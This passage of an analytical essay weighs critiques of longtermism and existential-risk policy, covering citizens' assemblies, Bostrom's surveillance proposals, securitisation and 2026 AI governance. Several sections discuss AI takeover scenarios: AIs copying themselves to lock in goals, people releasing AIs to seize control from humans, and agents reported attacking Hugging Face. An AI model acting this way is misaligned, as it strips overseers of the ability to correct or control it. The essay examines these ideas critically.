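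A less suspicious explanation is that AI is harder to ban than those experiments because it has many more customers. Cremer and Kemp say they have yet to see a convincing argument that banning it is too hard. They cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply lines during the Vietnam War. But no industry depended on that technology. Their suspicion also fits 2026 less well than 2021, since many people who worry about existential risk now want to slow AI down.

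### Letting more people decide

Cremer and Kemp's most important proposal is to submit the field's policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens, and to act only once a wider public has approved them. They also want surveys of what people hope for from the distant future, and they want the field to recruit beyond a few elite universities and rely less on moral philosophers. Their reasons are that the future of humanity is a shared project, that diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters will refuse extreme plans that might kill them.

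They support the claim about judgement with work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. In Hong and Page's model, everyone wants the same thing and differs only in how they look for it. That is a fair description of people trying to prevent an asteroid strike, but not of people who disagree about whether humanity should spread through the galaxy. Assemblies may help with that disagreement too, but the reason would have to be that everyone affected deserves a say.

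The claim that voters don't neglect catastrophic risks has some historical support. Democracies have been good at preventing famines, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. Cremer and Kemp also cite complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence for the claim. The complaints might equally show that voters sometimes reject technologies that would make them safer.

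An assembly would also exclude most of the people affected, as does every other way of making decisions about the distant future. A majority alive today could ban space settlement forever, or approve it and let the first settlers claim whole star systems. Either decision would bind later generations who had no vote. Assemblies are better suited to deciding what to do for the next ten or twenty years, with another vote at the end.

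### The institutions that produce the danger

Even a vote can offer a narrow choice if every option leaves the same institutions in charge. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermists do not examine the economic and political arrangements that cause harm. When Ord and William MacAskill discuss climate change, for example, they consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and international schemes to cut emissions, but she finds that they do not really acknowledge that people might need new values and substantial social change. In her view, the movement attracted money from billionaires partly because it did not threaten the system that made them rich.

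Crary traces this to a method that longtermism shares with effective altruism. Followers of both try to judge outcomes from no particular standpoint, by comparing the total well-being in each. She thinks people can't recognise injustice this way, because they need to know a society's history and how its members treat one another. Suppose a factory owner underpays each of his workers by $1,000 a year and then gives them each $1,000 as charity. Their incomes are the same as if he had paid them properly, but they depend on his goodwill for money he owes them.

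Some effective altruists reply that nothing in their method prevents them from supporting social movements or counting harms like this one. Crary answers that they would first have to recognise the harm, and that their detached view of the world hides it. That seems too strong, because a longtermist can read history and decide that being at another person's mercy makes a life worse. But she is right that a total leaves out such harms unless somebody thinks to include them, and researchers who depend on rich donors have less reason to look for them.

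In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas drive the attempt to build AI with general, human-level abilities. Torres still uses the label, writing in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that "TESCREAL folks" appeared to have coordinated the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

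An idea's origin can't refute it, so the fear of extinction isn't mistaken just because eugenicists held it. But origin can matter when people believe something mainly because others around them do. Suppose a researcher finds it obvious that enhanced minds would live better lives, and everyone in the office agrees. If people had to believe this to be hired, which is worth checking, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true. The evidence that an engineered virus could kill millions doesn't depend on who belongs to which movement. A single label also makes it easy to overlook present disagreements, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligent AI quickly and people who resign because they think it could kill everyone.

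### Futures between saved and lost

Some longtermists also doubt that avoiding catastrophe is enough. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes one person's impression that longtermists have become more concerned with risks that might not kill anybody, such as extreme concentrations of power.

The case against dividing futures into saved and lost is clearest in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which separates two ways of improving the future. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if a person does nothing, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If the person acts, these become P′ and K′. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the benefit of acting is

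(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen. If a good future is worth 100, the authoritarian world government in the article's bioterrorism example brings a gain of 1 in safety and a loss of 5 in quality, but anyone who follows maxipok counts only the gain in safety.

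The philosophers at Forethought show that maxipok wouldn't be justified even if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly any other, which they aren't sure is true. Someone might defend maxipok with this claim because it implies that a future in which people pursue the best would be wonderful, and the rest would be nearly worthless by comparison. But several groups might divide space among themselves, and only some of them might pursue what is best. If those groups controlled 30 per cent of the available resources, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its possible value. Anyone who helped them get 31 per cent would have done an enormous amount of good without preventing a catastrophe.

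Another defence is that only extinction has permanent effects, because dictatorships fall, borders move, and the effects of anything people do to improve society eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could make social arrangements permanent for the first time. A ruler's successors may reverse the ruler's policies, but an AI told to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and use them to check that its goals had not changed. The distances between stars might also make each settled system so easy to defend that whoever claimed it first would keep it. The Forethought philosophers think this kind of "lock-in" is at least as likely this century as extinction.

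The claim that a regime could last forever relies on technology that nobody has built, and on a prediction that the technology would keep working for longer than any institution has lasted. But a regime doesn't have to be permanent from the start. A dictator could use ten years in power to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and by then might have an AI that could enforce the dictatorship indefinitely.

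The article recommends delaying permanent decisions or improving the way people make them. Governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, write expiry dates into treaties on the rights of digital minds, and prevent any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. These measures achieve part of what Ord wanted from the long reflection, and they can begin before the world is safe.

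The proposal also makes it harder to set priorities. The Forethought philosophers suggest working on any "grand challenge", which they define as an event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Researchers already disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and it is hard to see how they could tell whether a clause in a space treaty would improve the future by 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

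### Could survival be worse than extinction?

If the value of the future can vary so widely, it might be negative. The Forethought article describes a possible future in which people use the solar system's resources to create a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Preventing extinction would make a future like this possible.

Whether survival is good in expectation depends on how likely terrible futures are and how much their badness counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if humanity survives, there is a 60 per cent chance of a good future worth 1, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible one, and a 39 per cent chance of one worth nothing. If the terrible future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, survival is worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. If it is a hundred times as bad, survival is worth 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. A person can therefore be fairly optimistic about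 the future and still conclude that extinction would be better.

Some theories of value seem to favor extinction over survival. Many people feel that a hundred billion happy people living in freedom would already be close to the best possible future, and that adding more would make little difference. Few feel this way about suffering, because torturing ten times as many beings seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one system full of happy people is nearly as good as things can get, but suffering in all of them would be 10²² times as bad as suffering in one, then even a tiny chance of that suffering outweighs the good future. The Forethought philosophers treat this result as a problem for the idea that goodness has an upper limit and badness doesn't, not as a reason to recommend extinction.

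One reason to expect a good future is that more people want to do good than harm. Most people's wants for themselves are also limited. Once they are rich enough, another house adds little to their lives, so even someone who cares only slightly about doing good might spend nearly all of a vast fortune on it. The scale of human suffering may also be a poor guide to the future. Evolution could explain why it is much easier to cause people agony than ecstasy. An injury can kill a person within minutes and end any chance of having more children, while nothing good can improve that chance as much so quickly. But people could design future minds to feel joy as intense as the worst pain.

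These arguments show that few people will want to create suffering for its own sake, but most people who have caused suffering on a large scale wanted something else. Slave owners wanted cheap labour, and factory farmers want cheap meat. If digital minds could suffer and were also useful workers, their owners might create billions of them without wishing them harm. Rich people can also be wrong about what is good, and *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people who use their resources to build endless temples to a favoured god. The case for expecting a positive future therefore depends on whether people will notice the suffering they cause and be willing to give something up to end it. They have sometimes done so, as when governments abolished slavery, but usually after a long delay.

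Even someone who expects the future to be slightly bad has better options than hoping for extinction. Extinction would probably kill everyone alive, and people can instead try to make the worst futures less likely. If humanity survives, it could still choose to end itself later, whereas it couldn't undo an extinction. That later choice matters most in the worst futures, but the victims of a permanent tyranny would have no way to make it.

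### Human survival and AI successors

Most people who hear "existential risk" probably think of *Homo sapiens* dying out. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes this everyday meaning from the academic one. Bostrom's definition allows for successors to the species, so machines could perhaps kill all humans and build a flourishing civilisation without causing an existential catastrophe.

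Some prominent people in the industry have welcomed the idea of AI successors. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession".

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he also quotes Sutton but worries more about utilitarians, who may want the same outcome out of kindness. If well-being is all that matters and a computer can produce more of it than a human body can, a utilitarian might prefer a universe of contented AIs to one with people in it. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction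 because AI would be morally superior, and that 5 per cent accept it because AI would be fitter for survival. Hendrycks doesn't support these estimates with a survey.

Hendrycks is concerned about what utilitarians would do if they had to choose, though he doesn't claim that anyone is planning an extinction. If the public voted to limit the power of AI and keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian might think this locked out an immensely better future, and release AIs that could take over. They could justify this by calculating that if a human-controlled future is worth 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance that AI would create one worth 1,000, handing over control has an expected value of 100.

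His evidence that people in the industry think this way is thinner. Much of it is friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect the staff of AI companies with effective altruism. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

Commenters in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* raised several objections, one being that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. Utilitarians can also favour human control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. Doubt about whether AIs feel anything is a weak reason to favour human control if the imagined AI future is large enough. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that the AIs could be happy, the gamble above is worth 1, the same as the human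 future, and a bigger AI civilisation would make it worth more. The possibility that AIs would suffer is a stronger reason, because the amount of suffering would also grow with the size of the civilisation.

Another commenter argued that someone who wants a universe of happy AIs must still solve the alignment problem, since an AI with arbitrary goals would have no reason to promote anyone's well-being. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* sets out a counterargument. If what matters is satisfying preferences, a utilitarian may not care whether those preferences resemble human ones. An AI that wanted something people find pointless, and got it, would add value just as a satisfied person does. On this view, research to give AIs human values might be roughly neutral, which helps explain why Hendrycks thinks utilitarians are unreliable defenders of humanity.

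He recommends a different theory, Eigenism, on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. This allows parents to put their own children before strangers, and humans to put humanity before machines. A commenter objected that closeness can also justify favouring one's own sex or race, and that the paper proposing the theory gives a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The theory would probably also give very little weight to people living a million years from now, since hardly anyone is connected to them.

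Hendrycks wants the US government to eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. Officials would then have to decide which moral beliefs disqualify a person from working on AI, and would gain considerable influence over the values of AI systems. A government can protect a public vote without judging anyone's philosophy by forbidding companies to give any AI control that people are unable to take back. That rule would apply equally to a utilitarian hoping for a happier universe and an executive who wanted to cut staff costs.

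## Could measures against extinction create dangerous powers?

The power to bar utilitarians from AI companies would be modest compared with some that writers on existential risk have considered. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) concludes that protecting civilisation from any dangerous invention, including those nobody can foresee, would take police who can watch everybody all the time and a global authority that can overrule any state. Whoever held those powers might be able to keep them forever.

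### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could start one with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Students would eventually have worked out the method, even if governments had closed every physics department. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people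 in the world today.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

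He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing, and pressure on states that refuse to do it |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
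| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A race to build superintelligent AI could be a Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer might release an unsafe system rather than lose its lead.

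Bostrom considers less drastic remedies and finds that none is enough. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and might itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would give people more time, but there may be no defence against some weapons. Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because if one attacker could kill a billion people, 4,000 potential attackers would be almost as dangerous as 8,000.

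### A camera around every neck

To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person each year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output.

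A global authority would have to deal with states that refused to take part. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that harbours pirates.

Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building the system. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Governments could instead build the system in advance and hold it in reserve. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

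Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its opinions on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that there was a better way to live. He says that he has not weighed all the arguments, and he does not judge whether these powers would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines.

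He therefore does not simply recommend a surveillance state, but some of his remarks could encourage people who want one. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protection on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that the necessary powers need not rely on "only fully legitimate means". These claims are about what would prevent devastation, not what would be right, but a government looking for a justification might ignore the difference.

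The case for these powers also looks weaker to someone whose main concern is existential risk. Humanity would probably recover from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, whereas a tyranny that could watch everyone might never fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5 per cent chance of leading to permanent collapse. The existential risk is then 0.5 per cent. If the Panopticon prevented the disaster but had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would save many lives in expectation but double the existential risk.

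### Who speaks for humanity?

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. A minister who calls an epidemic a health problem has to argue with other ministers about the budget, but one who convinces people that the nation's survival is at stake may get them to accept curfews and secret spending they would otherwise have rejected. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that scholars associate securitisation with greater executive power, secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights.

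Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, thinks that the survival of humanity should nevertheless be a matter of security. His argument has four steps:

1. People have created threats that could destroy civilisation or the human species.
2. Security means protecting something from threats to its survival.
3. National security protects the state, and pursuing it can make the threats to humanity worse.
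4. Governments therefore need a security policy that protects humankind.

Sears calls this policy "existential security", a term that Ord uses for a lasting state of low risk.

Nuclear deterrence illustrates the third step. A state that keeps nuclear weapons to protect its own people also exposes everyone to the risk that deterrence will fail. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a wargame in which teams played a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times. Three games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Lewis-Jones thinks that humanity's security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, but that states will pursue abolition only if they believe it serves their own national security. Sears later studied why the great powers fail to deal with existential risks, and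 *Two meetings*, a memoir of him in Global Policy, calls the result a theory of "macrosecuritisation failure".

If Sears's policy succeeded, someone would have to decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that this would be "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies. A powerful state could then pursue its own interests while claiming to act for everyone. They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat has a fairly direct cause, such as an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that might make some later harm possible, so there is always more to monitor. For example, a government protecting people from an engineered virus might expand its surveillance from one terrorist group to every biology student.

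Hobson and Corry go too far in saying that Bostrom advocates exceptional measures, because he declined to say whether such measures were desirable overall. They also don't estimate how likely the abuse is. But a historical case supports both them and Sears. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed international control of atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union saw this as a plan to preserve the American monopoly and rejected it. The proposal may have been sincere, but the only country with the bomb made it on humanity's behalf, and the arms race that followed put everyone in greater danger.

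### Can the stakes excuse anything?

Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism, now calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*. Torres gives the main reason in a Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. A leader who believed that a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighed the lives of billions of people might think that almost any means was justified.

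The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whom Current Affairs cites, gave a vivid example in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing the danger would save

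10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

in expectation. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so the president might conclude that it was right to kill them all with nuclear weapons.

A longtermist can answer that this calculation leaves out most of the consequences. A nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, and the chance that the war would end humanity is probably greater than one in a million. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations that seem to justify serious harm are almost never correct in practice. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that people who act without integrity could discredit the effort to protect humanity. Such limits follow from longtermism because breaking them would probably make the future worse, so they depend on the facts. If the president could kill everyone in Germany without risking a wider war or destroying trust in governments, this answer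 would be much weaker.

Rights provide a firmer limit. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there are near-absolute constraints against atrocities, and Current Affairs acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed constraints. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argues that Torres often misrepresents longtermists and overlooks how much they disagree with one another. This criticism has some merit here, because a person can be a longtermist and still believe that some acts are wrong even if they bring about the best outcome. Similarly, doctors believe in saving as many patients as possible, but they don't kill one healthy person to give the organs to five others.

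Such a limit has to be added to the theory, because nothing about the size of the future implies that people have rights. An added limit needn't be weak, but many people who believe in rights also think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake. They might let a government shoot down a hijacked airliner to save a city. If a right gives way to a million lives, it would seem to give way to an expected ten billion. To protect the people of Germany, a longtermist has to either treat the right as close to absolute or deny that a tiny chance of preventing extinction counts in the same way as saving a million people who will otherwise certainly die.

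Some longtermists appeal to moral uncertainty, the idea that people should take several moral theories seriously because they can't be sure which is right. Whether this helps depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose the president thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the total view is correct, and that otherwise only the 84 million deaths count. If the president multiplies the value of the future by that probability, the attack still saves an expected 100 million lives, more than the 84 million it takes. Under this method, the theory that assigns the largest values prevails, however doubtful it is. Bostrom and Ord have instead suggested an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain with each other. The total view's delegates, with 1 per cent of the seats, could not get the attack approved.

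These replies show that longtermists don't have to accept atrocities. They help less with the powers Bostrom describes, because a government could create most of them without doing anything so obviously wrong. A rule against killing innocent people doesn't prevent officials from reading everyone's messages or determine when an emergency is over, so laws and institutions have to do both.

### Keeping the power answerable

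Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent bodies must approve its use and officials see only the information they need. Cryptography could enforce some of this. He is unsure how well it would work in practice, and governments' experience with secret surveillance is not reassuring.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 a special court approved the programme, but the judges met in secret and heard only from the government. Most Americans learned about it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then reviewed the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.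 Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The court's approval was not enough, because the public also had to know about the programme and somebody independent had to check whether it worked.

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, propose a national body that would make more of this work public. They write about New Zealand, whose government keeps a register of about 42 national risks that the public can't inspect. They argue that the new body should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. They prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would work with a committee of members of parliament. The commissioner would publish long-term reports, test the government's plans for weaknesses and examine irreversible decisions. Citizens' juries and other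 public discussions would help to decide which risks people were willing to accept.

New Zealand's existing institutions give some idea of how this proposal might fare. The country has long had a parliamentary commissioner for the environment, whose advice governments sometimes seem to ignore. The law required a public health advisory committee to exist, but the committee lost its influence under a government that did not support it. The chief science adviser's series of reports on risk ended when Peter Gluckman left the post and the government changed. Boyd and Wilson therefore want the law to guarantee the new body's funding and require it to report regularly.

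A commissioner who can only advise is unlikely to become a tyrant, but also can't make anyone act. The demand for an "apolitical" body also conflicts somewhat with the demand for an accountable one. It makes sense to protect estimates of pandemic risk from ministers who would like them to be lower. But whether to close the borders or restrict research is a political decision, and voters should be able to remove the people who make it.

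Citizens' assemblies could give the public a say before an emergency, as Cremer and Kemp recommend. They have a mixed record on other difficult subjects. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66 per cent voted to remove it. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some at once and his government weakened others. Ordinary people seem able to deal with complicated evidence, but whether their recommendations change anything depends on what politicians have committed to do with them.

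An assembly also couldn't meet in time if a government had only a few hours to act, as Bostrom fears it might. But it could decide in advance what officials may do in those hours and how long their measures may last. For example, a law could let health officials order every laboratory that makes DNA to close for 14 days. The laboratories would then reopen unless parliament voted to keep them shut.

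### Voluntary rules for AI

In 2026 governments had far less power over AI than Bostrom's argument would give them. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding".

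The accord does poorly on several of Boyd and Wilson's criteria. The companies that create the danger are also mainly responsible for controlling it. An outside auditor could make them more accountable, but only if it can publish bad news and a company can't replace it for doing so. White House oversight isn't apolitical. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the government sees advanced AI partly as a national security issue, an approach Sears thought could make threats to humanity worse.

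Four days before the accord, the United States announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name for the talks, while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This is far from world government, since neither country can compel the other to do anything. The channel could still be useful if, for example, an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, because a quick explanation might keep Chinese officials from treating it as an attack. But about four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries and are not represented in talks that could affect their survival.

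Private companies can hold dangerous powers even when government powers are weak. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which kept a tool for breaking into well-protected computers away from criminals but also let a private company decide who could use it. The restriction was probably wise, but it is a small example of the problem Hobson and Corry describe, because people who protect everyone from a dangerous technology often end up controlling it.

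### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it benefits them. The warnings could attract investors, lead to rules too expensive for smaller competitors, or make companies look responsible while they avoid binding rules. The last two explanations imply that companies would support different laws, so we can compare each with what the companies did.

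California's SB 1047 was a good test of whether large AI companies want safety rules in order to burden small rivals. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small companies would have been exempt. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which large companies should have supported if they wanted to burden small rivals. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Anthropic asked for changes, after which Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

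OpenAI's record in those years fits the charge that it wanted to look responsible and avoid binding rules. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI may have wanted regulation and still thought that this particular law was badly written, but a company shouldn't get much credit for supporting rules in general if it opposes the specific ones on offer.

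Anthropic is harder to fit into this pattern. It endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before the bill became law. It gave up little by doing so, because it already published much of what the law requires, and it might benefit if its competitors had to do the same. Meta has warned much less about extinction and opposed SB 1047 anyway. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Marc Andreessen rejects the warnings altogether. People who want to avoid regulation evidently don't need to predict extinction, and it is often simpler for them to argue that there is no danger.

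This record therefore counts against the idea that companies warn in order to burden smaller rivals, though the charge of avoiding binding rules fits OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 fairly well. The claim about investors is harder to test, because a company can attract money by promising that its product will be powerful without saying it might kill everyone.

OpenAI's position had changed by September 2026, at least in public. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported on the 9th that the company wanted binding federal regulation. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and one national law might also be easier to comply with than several state laws. The accord it signed on the 29th placed no binding obligations on it. A better test of its commitment would be whether it supports a bill that lets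 a regulator stop one of its training runs.

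## Does concern about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics of the AI industry think even sincere warnings of extinction do harm. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price disputes said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on problems AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased results and loss of privacy.

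The complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms combines three claims. Readers who hear about extinction might worry less about harms such as biased software. Funders might spend less on these harms, and legislators might do less to regulate them. And talk of machines seizing power might lead people to overlook the companies and officials who decide how people use AI. These claims need different evidence. For example, an experiment can test what readers worry about, but it can't show where a foundation's money went.

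### What people worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

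| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact −0.42, likelihood +0.36 (10-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (5-point scale); impact +0.11, likelihood +0.07 (10-point scales) |

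Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the February result in the table was clearly significant. It goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about existential risks thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms too. The fall in perceived impact in May fits the claim, but it just missed the threshold and did not recur in June.

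Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate one outcome as vastly worse than another.

The experiments are good evidence that people who read a few warnings about extinction do not stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reading such warnings every week for a year. Participants also rated the dangers without having to choose between them. A person can rate both eight out of ten but have time to write to a politician about only one. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

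Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say, based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala's team works in advocacy and communications, so they have campaigning experience but also a professional interest in the choice of message. If they are right, extinction warnings are unlikely to crowd out other worries, although groups that rely on these warnings may be wasting their money. The test took place before the summer of 2026, when the warnings reached far more people.

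### Money, laws and headlines

Foundations can change their priorities even when public opinion stays the same, and AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, thinks this has happened with AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks are serious but say that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also cite job advertisements from August 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic offered fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers.

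They also describe how a funder can gain influence. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

This evidence shows that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that anyone else lost them. A $100 million donation to AI safety takes money away from research on discrimination only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research, rather than, for example, bednets.

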